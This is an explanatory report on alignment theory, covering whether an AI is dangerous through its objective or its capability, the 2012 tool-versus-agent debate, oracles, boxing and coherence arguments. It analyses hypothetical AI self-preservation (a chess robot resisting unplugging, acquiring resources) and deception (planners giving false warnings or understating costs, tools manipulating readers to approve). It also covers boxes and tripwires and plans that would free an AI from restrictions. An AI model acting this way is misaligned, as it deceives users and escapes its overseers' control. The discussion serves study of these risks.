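# Whether an AI system is a dangerous agent or a safe tool: its objective or its capability

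## Agents, tools, objectives and boxes

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend, distinguish between agents and tools. An *agent* selects its outputs for the effects they will have, while a *tool* computes an answer and reports it, without selecting the answer for its effects. A program that trades shares to make money is an agent in this sense, and a program that adds up a column of figures is a tool. Some writers have proposed building even very powerful AI as a tool. *Tool AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about AI and rationality, credits Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, with coining the name "tool AI" for this idea.

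Whether the proposal could work depends on whether an agent is dangerous because of what it pursues or because of how good it is at pursuing things. In *Math for AI Safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) supports the first view by pointing out that the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb. He adds that a friendly goal is not enough, since a drone whose map mislabels a highway as the delivery address will set the pizza down in traffic. He also treats agency as a matter of degree, with a thermostat near the bottom of the scale and a chess engine, which plans many moves ahead, some way above it. Such a scale is usually called *goal-directedness*, the degree to which a system's behaviour is explained by its use of its abilities to reach a goal.

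People disagree about whether a harmless objective would keep an AI system harmless if it were far more capable than a delivery drone. Nobody disputes that goals matter for the drone.

### What an objective scores

An *objective* is the standard by which a system's search or training ranks possible outputs or actions. *Capability* is how well a system can find outputs or actions that score highly on a given objective. A system's objective can change while its capability stays the same. For example, if a programmer flips the sign of a chess program's scoring rule, the program searches as deeply as before but plays to lose.

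The standard way to write an objective down comes from economics. A *utility function* is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for preferred outcomes. An *expected utility maximiser* is a system that picks the action whose outcomes, weighted by their probability, have the highest average utility. For an action *a* that average is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the system takes action *a*, and U(*o*) is the utility of that outcome. Suppose a chess program counts a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A sharp move that wins 60% of the time and otherwise loses has an expected utility of 0.6. A quiet move that wins 30% of the time and otherwise draws has 0.3 + 0.35 = 0.65, so the program plays the quiet move.

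The formula leaves open what an "outcome" is, and a good deal of the dispute turns on this. The *domain* of a utility function is the kind of thing it scores. An *objective over outputs* scores an answer by properties of the answer itself, whatever the answer later causes. An *objective over observations* scores what the system receives, such as a reward signal. An *objective over the external world* scores states of affairs outside the system, which its outputs can help to bring about. (A utility function can also score whole histories, meaning everything the system has observed and done.)

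Small changes of wording can move an objective from one domain to another. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) describes a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If the robot's utility function rewards a high number in the register, its best plan is to increment the register without playing chess. That plan earns nothing if the utility function rewards actual wins.

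### One route planner, three objectives

Imagine a route planner with one map, one search procedure and one model of how its driver behaves. It can show one of three messages: route 1, route 2, or route 1 with a false warning that the destination closes in half an hour, which would make the driver speed. The planner's model contains the following figures, all in minutes.

| Message on the screen | Travel time on the map | Average error of the forecast | Average time until the driver arrives |
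|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1, forecast 40 | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Route 2, forecast 35 | 35 | 10 | 35 |
| Route 1, forecast 40, with the false warning | 40 | 10 | 30 |

In the first case, the objective is the shortest travel time on the fixed map, so the planner shows route 2. Its model of the driver does not affect the ranking, because nothing the driver does can change any number on the map.

If the objective is instead the accuracy of the planner's own forecast, checked against the arrival time that the driver's phone later reports, it is an objective over observations. The planner shows route 1 because that route is easier to predict, and the driver loses five minutes. The message is honest, but the planner has already begun to select its answer for what will happen once someone acts on it.

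Finally, suppose the objective is the driver's actual arrival time. The planner gives the false warning. The forecast on the screen is now wrong by ten minutes and the driver is speeding, but the score has no penalty for either.

The planner needed no more knowledge or search power to produce the third result than the first. It is a tool with the map objective and an agent with the arrival objective, although in both cases it can only put words on a screen.

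Capability also matters in the example. Without a model of how drivers respond to warnings, the planner picks route 2 under either objective, so a tester comparing the two versions would find no difference. The difference appears only once the planner can predict people, and it grows as the predictions improve. A better search finds a better route under the map objective, but under the arrival objective it also finds better ways to influence the driver.

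A reader in the discussion under *Superintelligence 16*, a 2014 post in an online reading group, described Google Maps much like the first planner. Its goal, if it has one, is to arrange the pixels on the user's screen so that they show the shortest route, and it is indifferent between states of the world that leave those pixels unchanged. Another reader imagined a later version that sends drivers along different roads to prevent jams and tunes itself on records of where they went. Users would still type in a start and a destination, but the objective would now be about traffic rather than the map on the screen. The example therefore assumes that the objective stays as the designer set it, which a real developer would have to ensure.

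### Oracles and boxes

An *oracle* is a system that acts only by answering questions. *Thinking inside the box*, by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, uses the term this way and finds that even such a narrow design presents considerable challenges. The definition specifies how the system acts on the world but not what its objective is, so all three route planners are oracles, including the one that lies. A *box* is any restriction on the channels through which a system can receive information or affect the world.

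In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the ways of keeping a very capable system safe into *capability control*, which limits what the system can do, and *motivation selection*, which shapes its goals.

Katja Grace's reading-group summary *Superintelligence 13* (2014) lists the main methods of capability control. Boxing minimises the system's interaction with the outside world. Incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that cooperating is in its interest. Stunting restricts its faculties or its information, and tripwires test it without its knowledge and shut it down if it crosses a set limit. EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* lists four kinds of motivation selection, the other family of methods. Direct specification writes the desired values or rules into the system. Domesticity gives it goals that limit how much it tries to interfere with. Indirect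 normativity has it work out the right values by some procedure, and augmentation starts from a system whose motives are already acceptable and makes it more intelligent.

Bostrom's label "capability control" covers more than changes to capability as defined above. Stunting lowers capability, but a box leaves the search as strong as it was and restricts where the results can go. Incentive methods depend on the objective, because a promised reward won't influence a system whose objective gives the reward no weight. Domesticity, like a box, is meant to limit the system's effect on the world, but it works by shaping the objective.

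Grace doubts that boxes, stunting and tripwires solve much by themselves, because they may only hold a system back until someone less careful builds an unrestricted one. She allows that this could be too pessimistic, since a restricted system might still do very useful work. Stunting is also difficult because a system weak enough to be safe may be too weak to be useful, and a strong one may infer a lot from little information. One of her readers pointed out that the scheme seems to assume that intelligent things are agents. A system with great cognitive ability that was not much like an agent, which is roughly what advocates of tool AI have in mind, would fit awkwardly in either family.

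### Almost any goal with almost any intelligence

Comparing planners that differ only in their objective makes sense only if ability and objective can vary separately. Bostrom (2012) defends this assumption in *The Superintelligent Will* as the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a superintelligent system's only goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which is close to what this report calls capability.

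One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent system would discover moral truths and act on them. Bostrom can accept that such truths exist, and even that they motivate anyone who fully grasps them. A system might plan superbly but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them, or it might have other desires strong enough to override them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

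Bostrom concedes that a very simple system may have no room for a complicated goal, and that a mind that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The larger limitation is that the thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Which combinations training tends to produce is an empirical question. Bostrom notes that the thesis does not make it easy to give a superintelligent system a chosen goal. It gives no reason to expect intelligence alone to make a system benevolent, or to expect its final goal to be malevolent.

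### Reasons to survive and to acquire

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that a harmless goal does not make it safe to give an AI system unlimited intelligence. The orthogonality thesis, on its own, would favour the opposite view. Omohundro expected sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design to have several "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. These include improving themselves, protecting themselves, protecting their own utility functions, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently.

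In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) again uses his standard example, a chess robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible. If someone unplugs the robot, it wins no more games. That outcome has very low utility, so maximising expected utility favours actions that prevent it. More computing power would improve the robot's play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to get both. It would break into computers and rob banks if those were the effective means, because its utility function doesn't penalise harm. It also has a reason to resist being changed to play checkers as well, since it would then play less chess.

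Suppose the chess robot expects to win *N* more games if it keeps running, there is a probability *q* that someone unplugs it first, and preventing this would take time in which it could have won *c* games. It expects (1 − *q*)*N* wins if it does nothing and *N* − *c* if it acts, so acting is better whenever *qN* is greater than *c*. If *N* is 1,000 and *c* is 5, even a 1% chance of being unplugged makes acting better, with 995 expected wins instead of 990. The inequality does not depend on chess and holds for any objective that counts future results, which is why Omohundro could claim so much generality.

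The inequality also shows where the argument can fail. A *myopic objective* counts only results within the current step or episode. If the robot's objective counts only the game on the board, *N* is 1, and removing a 1% risk is worth a hundredth of a game. For the planner that scores routes on a fixed map, *N* has no counterpart, because a route's length on the map is the same whether or not the planner is running tomorrow. In the register example, Omohundro's remedy for a robot that would tamper with its own counter was to define utility over what actually happens in the world, but such an objective gives the robot a reason to stay switched on.

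Bostrom restated the argument more cautiously. An *instrumental goal* is one pursued because it helps to achieve a further goal. His *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge, because people file tax returns for good instrumental reasons without having a drive to do so. He also allowed exceptions. An agent may not try to gather resources if doing so would take too much effort, or if rivals already hold everything within its reach.

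Bostrom's examples show how easily one kind of objective can be mistaken for another. One imagined system tries to maximise how many decimals of pi get calculated. This sounds like pure computation, but it is an objective about the future of the world, so the system has a use for every computer it could build. An objective over outputs would instead score a string of digits by how many are correct. A modest target doesn't help much either. A system that maximises the probability that it has made 32 paperclips can always recount them and then check its counting equipment, as long as checking carries no penalty and no other action scores higher. The trouble here comes from scoring a fact about the world that the system can never be completely certain of.

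Neither author offered a proof, and both reasoned about idealised agents that are good at finding the best means to their ends. (Mathematicians have since proved results about power-seeking in simplified models.)

### The two answers

According to one answer, an AI system is dangerous because of its objective. Capability amplifies whatever the objective already favours, so a system whose objective covers only its own outputs could become extremely capable and still have no reason to deceive its users or resist being switched off. On this view, the arrival-time planner is dangerous because of what it scores, and changing what it scores would remove the danger.

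The other answer is that sufficient capability makes an AI system dangerous whatever its stated objective. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a funder of AI safety research, quoted a slogan of Bostrom's in a conversation with Karnofsky that GiveWell (2011) published: "When dumb, smarter is safer… however, when smart, smarter is more dangerous." A more recent version of this answer appears in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page argues that engineers cannot get a docile tool just by wanting one, because training that makes AI systems more effective also tends to make them more driven and more like agents.

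The second answer depends largely on the word "stated". Its defenders can fully accept the orthogonality thesis and grant that a superhumanly capable map-reader with no goals concerning drivers is possible. But they doubt that training a system hard enough to make it that capable will produce one.

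## The 2012 argument over whether a tool has an objective

Karnofsky made his case for tools in May 2012, in a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a research organisation that studied how to build "Friendly AI", its term for very capable AI systems with goals compatible with human welfare. A LessWrong user reposted the relevant part as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Karnofsky criticised the institute for assuming that any artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, would be an agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, and Stuart Armstrong replied within about two months.

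None of the participants had such a system to examine, so they argued about designs. A design can be described in a few lines, and anyone can then ask what a program built that way would do.

### Two sets of instructions

Karnofsky's tool and his agent both use a fixed body of data *D* to calculate which action would maximise *P*, a parameter the user wants to be high. The agent then carries out that action. The tool instead summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate results and other actions that would also give a high *P*. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can run the same program in either mode. Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, acted as an agent on air, but it could also have listed its candidate answers with a score beside each.

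Karnofsky argued that neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to maximise anything, so it is a "category error" to describe the program as wanting a high *P*. He expected such a tool to make mistakes, for example by misreading a question and ranking the wrong option first, but saw no reason to expect trickery. He granted that someone could fit a utility function to any behaviour, including that of Google Maps, but argued that no such function drives the program.

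Karnofsky had already answered three objections. One was that a tool may need more data to score its options well, and gathering data is a way of acting on the world. He replied that the tool treats its data, *D*, as fixed. If more data would help, the tool can print a recommendation to collect it, with reasons, and people can decide. They might later let the tool collect some kinds of data without review, once those kinds of collection had proved safe.

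Another objection was that powerful AI would probably come from a program rewriting its own code, and that this process would produce an agent. Karnofsky thought a tool could rewrite itself a set number of times, or until it reached some threshold of intelligence, and yield a new tool. He also expected software capable of this to be very useful as a tool already.

Some people had also argued to Karnofsky that developers would build agents anyway, to gain power quickly and outrun rival teams. He thought anyone reckless enough to do this would be unlikely to use a theory of Friendly AI even if one existed, because it would slow the project down. He suggested security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

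The reply about data is stronger than the one about rewriting. With *D* fixed, the program has no step at which new data could raise a score. The reply about rewriting assumes that the output of each round still consists of the same two steps, which someone would have to verify.

### The program line by line

A year earlier, Karnofsky had described the tool in pseudocode, a sketch of a program in near-English, in his emails with Tallinn, which GiveWell published. Here is the pseudocode with shorter names:

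```
U = interpret(request)
for each action a in the list A:
    o = predict(a, D)
    if U(o) is the highest so far: best = a
report(best)
```

The first line turns the user's request into a utility function *U*. Karnofsky wanted this step to interpret requests about as well as a person would. His tool therefore contains a utility function, a new one for each request, although he later wrote that a tool has no "driving" utility function.

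The loop goes through a list of possible actions, which is fixed in advance like the data. For each action, `predict` returns an outcome and *U* scores it, and the program keeps the action with the best score. Karnofsky imagined `predict` as the method people use to turn data into predictions, running on much better hardware. He thought only `predict` had to do more than existing people and computers could.

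The last line opens a display similar to a route map, and no line carries out the chosen action. The display breaks the action into parts and shows predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

When Karnofsky asked which function worried him, Tallinn named `predict`. He said a very hard question might require an enormous amount of computing, and asked what would guarantee that the search for an answer had no harmful side effects. He compared the function to a rug with all the design's problems swept under it. Karnofsky replied that any program that compares actions has to estimate the consequences of each action without performing it, as people do. He saw no point at which evaluating a formula would turn into interfering with the world.

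A reader of the reposted objection found a more specific gap in the same function. `predict(a, D)` could mean what would happen if people carried out action *a*, or what would happen if the program displayed *a*. The two are the same for a route on a fixed map, but they differ for a plan that people might reject or misunderstand. On the second reading, the program ranks its outputs by the effects of showing them, which makes it an agent even though it still has no line that executes anything. Karnofsky evidently meant the first reading, but the pseudocode is compatible with both.

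Tallinn also thought it would be easy to attach a "master" program that keeps asking the tool for the best action and then performs it. His example was a loop that asks which packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that this was probably easy. He called his own tool enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He worried more about a person using it to take control of the world than about Tallinn's loop. Better prediction increases this danger even if the tool has no objective concerning the world, since the user supplies one.

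### Goals for deciding how to think

Yudkowsky had rejected the idea of a question-answerer without goals four years earlier, in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008). He argued that an AI system needs goals to decide how to think. It has to plan what to learn, extract what matters from its sensory information, pick one answer from all the possible ones and improve its own code. Superintelligent answers are a tiny fraction of what a computer could print, so something in the system has to steer towards them. He thought people overlook this because answering feels effortless. Someone who replies "7:30" when asked the time doesn't feel that they are pursuing a goal, but they did want to answer, and they relied on a watch they had bought and on having learned as an infant to turn their head.

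Karnofsky found the passage vague and said that it failed to deal with ordinary software, which finds good answers without being an agent. But Yudkowsky's argument establishes that a system which reliably finds rare, good answers must favour some candidates over others by some standard, and that standard is an objective. The argument doesn't establish what the objective must be about. A program that sorts a million names picks one arrangement from an astronomical number, but its objective concerns only the order of the names. Yudkowsky's list of things to be steered also doesn't distinguish choosing an answer, which can happen entirely inside the computer, from acquiring information, which may involve the world outside it.

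In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, described a more passive machine. It takes in information, combines it into one huge probability distribution and halts. People can then use the distribution to find, for example, how likely one event is given another. A commenter called Vladimir objected that assembling accurate beliefs is a goal like any other, so the machine would have the usual reason to acquire resources. Legg asked why it would, since the program takes in data, runs the update and stops, like an extremely fancy version of the file-compression program gzip. Vladimir admitted that his case was not conclusive.

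Yudkowsky worried instead that the machine might have to run dangerous AI programs inside its model to predict a world that might contain them. He did not rule out that people could build a passive system of this kind, but he was "extremely doubtful" of passively safe superintelligence in any form. Legg saw the danger in the people around the machine, who might realise that it would predict better if they modified it to collect its own data.

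Legg's machine is a good counterexample to the claim that prediction itself requires goals about the world. But it is a weak guide to what anyone could build, because Legg imagined it running on a computer of "thought-experiment-crazy" size, whereas a real system would have to be selective about what it computed.

Some writers settled the matter by making goals part of the definition of AI. According to LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI*, a machine that only answers questions and has no goals is a calculator, not an AI. Karnofsky noticed that Omohundro's paper on AI drives similarly defines an AI as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. Neither definition helps determine whether a very capable machine without goals would be dangerous.

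### Why the explanation needs its own standard

Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He allowed that a tool might be the best design but disputed that it was simple or obviously safe. He counted four components that Karnofsky had named without explaining how they would work: one to work out what the user wants, one to model the world, one to find a good plan without trying every plan, and one to explain the plan to the user.

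The planning component matters because the loop in the pseudocode tries every action, which no real program could do for a hard problem. Route planners already take shortcuts in their search, some of which guarantee only that the chosen route is within a known factor of the best one. Yudkowsky also used the example of the Rubik's Cube, where anyone can count the moves in a proposed solution, but researchers needed 15 years to prove that some position requires at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. On harder problems, the resulting plan will depend on both the utility function and which plans the search method can easily generate. A tool that beat humanity at such problems would have to do original computer science and write its own programs, which is much more than running human prediction on faster hardware.

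Most of the dispute about objectives, though, is about how the tool explains its answers. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A planning tool might print a DNA sequence for a protein that supposedly cures cancer, and no human could verify how the protein would fold. Yudkowsky expected that after taking a dozen answers on trust, users would ask for plans they could understand. The program would then also need a standard for ranking possible explanations.

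In Yudkowsky's attempt at a more formal version, the program models the user and the universe, then picks as its explanation the message *m* that it predicts will bring *B*(*m*), the user's beliefs after reading *m*, closest to the facts. The program can raise its score by changing either the user's beliefs or the facts they are supposed to match. Both are outside the program, so the rule gives it an objective in the world even though it sounds like a definition of honesty.

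To show what could go wrong, he adapted an example from a commenter, Viliam Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program answers that the patient will die soon and unavoidably, and that the report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction come true.

The example needs two mistakes. Someone has defined success as the absence of the disease, so that death counts as a cure, and someone has let the program score its report by what happens after the patient reads it. If the disease is curable and the program instead checks its forecast against what would happen to a patient who never saw it, "You will die soon" is false, and printing it would not improve the program's score. The first mistake could still lead to a terrible recommendation, but the patient would see it and could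 refuse.

Other standards fail in other ways. If the program scores how good the final result is, it may say something false that leads people to that result. If it scores how happy people are, it can raise the score by talking them into taking drugs. Yudkowsky described the general case as a program with a webcam for input, a monitor for output and a criterion that covers some combination of the monitor, the people looking at it and the rest of the world. Calling the program a planning oracle does not specify which combination, and he wrote that the instruction to make suggestions without doing anything was "just more English".

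Karnofsky answered in the comments with a design in which the explanation has no objective. He based it on AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. The program would calculate AIXI's best policy and print it using a fixed procedure that isn't driven by a utility function. Another fixed procedure would answer questions about the policy's effects, and the program would contain no code for carrying out the policy. People would study the output and adjust the program until the policies looked safe.

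Yudkowsky replied that AIXI was a poor starting point. It scores only its own sensory input, so it cannot represent a goal about the outside world, and its internal models need not contain anything a person would recognise. He thought it "not unthinkable" that some other kind of planner's plans could be translated for human use without any reasoning about what humans understand, though he thought this would be hard at the very least. He added that every action has too many effects for anyone to list them neutrally. A plan to free up computer storage might work by overwriting everyone's music. If the program doesn't know that people value music, it may leave the overwriting out of its summary.

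The music example shows that a good explanation has to draw on facts about what people care about, but it can do so without being scored by its effect on them. A rule could require the program to mention every predicted change that matters a great deal by the user's own values. Such a rule would need a detailed model of those values and could be as hard to write as Yudkowsky feared. But an explanation would get the same score whether the user was persuaded by it, ignored it or never read it.

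### Armstrong's summaries

In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong imagined asking a superintelligent tool to prevent human suffering. An agent given this task might kill everyone, whereas a tool would list that plan alongside one that cures all diseases, and people could choose between them. He thought that in practice the list would be long and consist mostly of ways to kill or lobotomise people, though the designers would at least learn from it that they had to revise the request.

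But an effective plan to kill all humans will be a series of steps, such as running a certain algorithm, funding a certain laboratory and emailing a certain politician, with no label stating the result. Readers would depend on the tool's summary to know where the steps led, so the tool would need a criterion for good summaries. Armstrong concluded that this criterion takes the place of the utility function in a Friendly agent, and that designers can get it wrong in the same ways. If the criterion is that people will later agree the summary was good, one high-scoring plan is to turn the tool into an agent that rewires people until they agree. If designers try to define a good summary without mentioning anyone's reaction, they may leave out something important, such as human autonomy, and the plans will sacrifice it.

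The designers also could not easily test the criterion by asking people to choose between sample summaries, because those people would not know what was being summarised. The designers could practise on toy problems, but Armstrong doubted that success there would carry over to plans affecting the whole future of humanity.

Some readers thought he was assuming a system that nobody could inspect. One pointed to Bayesian spam filters, which sort email better than people in some respects, even though developers understand how they work. Another replied that machine learning at the time was already less transparent than that, except for a few simple methods.

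Armstrong made two further claims about the plans, which he said "will have preferences" even if the AI has none. First, a tool could not usefully propose killing Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude, because people would notice and stop. Only plans that people could not stop, or would not want to stop until too late, would achieve anything, so those would rank highest. Second, a superintelligent tool is one of its owners' most useful resources, so the best plans will tend to use it, either by having people return to it constantly for advice or by releasing it from its restrictions.

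### Reporting a plan and getting it adopted

A commenter answered that a tool tries to report correctly which plans would give a high *P*, not to produce an output that makes *P* high. The discussion used the example of a town that wants a sturdy bridge. The figures below are invented for this report and assume that a bridge gets built only if the town accepts the plan it sees.

| Message | Chance of a sturdy bridge if the town carries out the plan | Chance that the town accepts | Chance of a sturdy bridge once the message is on the screen |
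|---|---|---|---|
| Steel bridge, true cost | 95% | 40% | 38% |
| Timber bridge, true cost | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Steel bridge, cost understated | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |

A program that correctly reports the best plan and the cost it has calculated shows the first message, even though the town will probably reject the plan. A second program, with the same predictions, picks whichever message is most likely to get a bridge built, so it shows the third, which contains a lie.

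Armstrong's point about Abdul and Beatrice depends on the last column. Hiding an objectionable plan or favouring a seductive one improves a program's score only if the program scores its messages by what the town does next. If it ranks plans by how well they would work when carried out, it can list the murders openly.

His point about plans that use the AI still holds for the first column of figures. If the tool is the best engineer available, letting it supervise the construction raises the chance of a sturdy bridge, and an accurate report will show this. Designers could remove such plans from the list of permitted actions if they could recognise them all. Otherwise, the report's readers have to notice that they are being advised to let the tool supervise, and decline.

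Armstrong also saw a technical problem with scoring plans as if people would carry them out. The probability of an outcome given a plan is undefined if the plan has probability zero. A program that is certain people will reject a plan could therefore give that plan any description. Another commenter replied that agents need a solution to this problem too, since they also evaluate actions they will not take. Armstrong largely agreed.

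Commenters on Armstrong's post nearly agreed that what mattered was whether *P* includes how the operators respond to seeing a plan. One commenter observed that if it does, the consequences of producing the plan start to count. If it doesn't, it may be harder to say what makes a plan good, because the natural measure of a plan's quality is its expected consequences.

A LessWrong post from July 2012, *Tool/Agent distinction in the light of the AI box experiment*, asked whether a tool that gets its user to do things is just a weak agent acting through a human. A reader replied that a calculator also gets people to do things, and may even make them fail a test if they misplace a bracket. Every useful answer influences someone, but a calculator prints the same sum whatever its user will do with it, whereas the program that understates the cost of the bridge selected its message because of what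 the town would do.

### A mathematics oracle

Most of these examples are about plans for the world, which makes it hard to keep the world out of the objective. Another commenter on *Tools versus agents* proposed a system that would do nothing but mathematics. It receives a set of axioms and a statement, and it has to output a proof or a disproof as fast as possible. It knows its own source code, and it can write and run programs in a virtual computer with an exactly specified design. After each problem, its operators restore it to its initial state. Its utility function is

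*U* = 1/*T*

where *T* is the number of cycles of the virtual computer that pass before it produces a correct output.

Suppose a direct search would take 1,000,000 cycles. The oracle could instead use 200,000 cycles to write a better search program that finishes in another 300,000. Then *T* falls to 500,000 and *U* doubles. The oracle therefore has a reason to improve its own methods, which is one of the drives Omohundro predicted. The oracle's inventor accepted that it had the ingredients for rapid self-improvement.

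He still called it provably safe, because it knows nothing about the outside world. It has only some axioms, a statement, its own code and a description of an ideal computer, and it could not work out from these which of countless possible worlds it was in. Resetting it between problems prevents it from accumulating clues.

The utility function also provides some of the protection. *T* counts cycles of a specified virtual machine, so running that machine on faster hardware doesn't change the score. If *T* had been measured in seconds, a bigger physical computer would have raised the score, and the objective would have extended to the physical world.

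The reset also matters for incentives, because *U* covers a single problem. An oracle that added up its scores over all future problems would benefit from having people ask it easier questions. A trivial theorem solved in 10 cycles would earn it 0.1, as much as 100,000 hard theorems that take 1,000,000 cycles each. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky had imagined an extreme case in which the universe is filled with tiny users who ask tiny questions and get fast answers.

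Another reader objected that a system confined to abstract mathematics would not change the world. The reader thought it would become interesting once someone added knowledge of physics, and potentially very dangerous once it knew enough about the Earth, and humans in particular. The inventor answered that mathematics was immensely useful by itself, and that people could use the oracle to study a superintelligence safely.

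The objection is right that the oracle can't design an engine without some physics, but adding knowledge doesn't change the formula for *U*. Suppose the operators add the laws of mechanics to the axioms and ask for a proof that a certain beam will hold a certain load. The oracle is still scored on producing a valid proof in as few cycles as possible. If the operators also add a perfect model of the engineer who will read the proof, the oracle could predict the engineer's reaction, but that reaction comes after *T* is fixed, so it doesn't affect *U*. Similarly, a model of drivers wouldn't help the planner that scores routes on a fixed map.

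Knowledge of the world makes the answers more dangerous in the hands of people, as Karnofsky said of his own tool. It also makes operators more likely to ask questions whose answers can't be checked the way a proof can. A computer can check whether a proof follows from its axioms, but no such check exists for "What should the city do about traffic?" or "Is this explanation clear?" Someone has to replace the word "correct" in the definition of *T*, and the easiest replacements are that the users approve of the answer or that things turn out well after they follow it. Either standard would make the model of the engineer valuable, so the incentive to manipulate would come from the change in standard rather than from the knowledge itself.

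### Whether a standard can leave out the reader

A program can clearly score some answers without counting the effect of showing them to people. The length of a route on a fixed map and the validity of a proof are the same whoever reads them. Plans are harder to score because a plan's quality depends on what would happen if people carried it out. A program can still rank plans by those results without counting the effect of showing them. However, the phrase "if people carried it out" needs a careful definition, and an honest report may recommend something dreadful.

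Explanations are the hardest case. Karnofsky's fixed printing procedure ignores the reader's reaction, but it may produce pages that nobody can follow. A rule based on a model of the reader's values might do better while still ignoring the reaction, if someone could write it. The obvious way to improve on either is to reward explanations that people understand or approve of, but then the objective again depends on the effect on the reader. So Karnofsky was right that a tool need not have an objective over the world. Yudkowsky was also right that the word "report" hides a choice of objective that designers could easily get wrong.

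One coherent counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim. The mathematics oracle refutes the claim that any system which searches hard for answers must care about its readers, and the dying patient refutes the claim that a program which only displays text never has a reason to mislead. Neither example shows how often real systems would resemble it, or whether a developer who asked for one objective would get another. A commenter asked Armstrong to state as a theorem that a sufficiently powerful tool is indistinguishable from an agent. Armstrong replied that the theorem was probably false and that there was "some daylight" between the two, "just not much", though the designs don't show how large the difference is.

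The emails between Karnofsky and Tallinn ended similarly. Tallinn agreed that Karnofsky's tool was possible. But he put the probability below 10%, and probably below 1%, that the first artificial general intelligence would be such a tool, have no side effects and never be used to create a different kind of AI. Karnofsky thought something close to this was very likely, and attributed their disagreement to philosophy and to intuitions about how people would behave.

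He later gave up one argument from authority. In 2016, writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell, he recalled guessing that AI experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned about the risks, and that the tool–agent distinction might be one of them. After getting to know the field, he concluded that no academic discipline had the relevant expertise. That removed a reason to assume that experts had already settled the question in favour of tools, but it did not affect the argument about the designs themselves.

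## Whether competence forces a system to maximise expected utility

At the end of the 2012 exchange, Armstrong doubted that anyone could prove a powerful tool indistinguishable from an agent. Other writers, including Yudkowsky, thought the mathematics of rational choice came close to providing such a proof. Their reasoning, usually called a *coherence argument*, is that a system which doesn't behave like an expected utility maximiser will sometimes give up things it values for nothing. A sufficiently capable system would not do that, so it will behave like an expected utility maximiser, whatever its designers intended. If every such maximiser is also an agent, tools can exist only below some level of capability.

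### Four axioms and a theorem

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a utility function can sum up an agent's preferences. They considered preferences between *lotteries*, meaning lists of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 70% chance of a steel bridge and a 30% chance of no bridge. Their theorem has four axioms:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent between them.
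- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between A and C is worse than B.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a half chance of A to a half chance of B when the other half is the same in both lotteries. The same goes for any other mixture.

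Levine gives the result in modern form. If the preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a function *u* such that the agent likes lottery *L* at least as much as lottery *M* exactly when

Σ *L*(*o*) × *u*(*o*) ≥ Σ *M*(*o*) × *u*(*o*)

where *L*(*o*) is the probability that *L* gives to outcome *o*. The function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. The converse also holds, so an agent that breaks any of the axioms has no such function.

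Suppose a town's planning program prefers a steel bridge to a timber bridge and a timber bridge to none. Set the utility of the steel bridge at 1 and of no bridge at 0. If the program is indifferent between a guaranteed timber bridge and an 80% chance of a steel one, the timber bridge has a utility of 0.8. The program must then choose the timber bridge over a 70% chance of a steel one.

The utility function is a compact description of the choices. With 100 outcomes there are 4,950 pairs to compare, but 100 numbers determine the choice in every pair and between any lotteries over those outcomes. The theorem does not require the program to store or calculate these numbers. It also does not specify what counts as an outcome. Levine's example is a trajectory, a whole history that includes states of the world the agent cannot see.

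### Paying to go round in a circle

The theorem gives no reason why a capable system should satisfy the axioms. People usually argue that it should by appealing to the *money pump*, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off by its own standards.

A program that buys train tickets breaks transitivity if it prefers noon to evening, morning to noon, and evening to morning. Suppose it will pay $1 for each improvement and starts with an evening ticket and $100. It pays $1 to swap the evening ticket for a noon one, $1 to swap that for a morning one, and $1 to swap that for an evening one. It now has the ticket it started with and $97, and after 33 such rounds it has the same ticket and $1.

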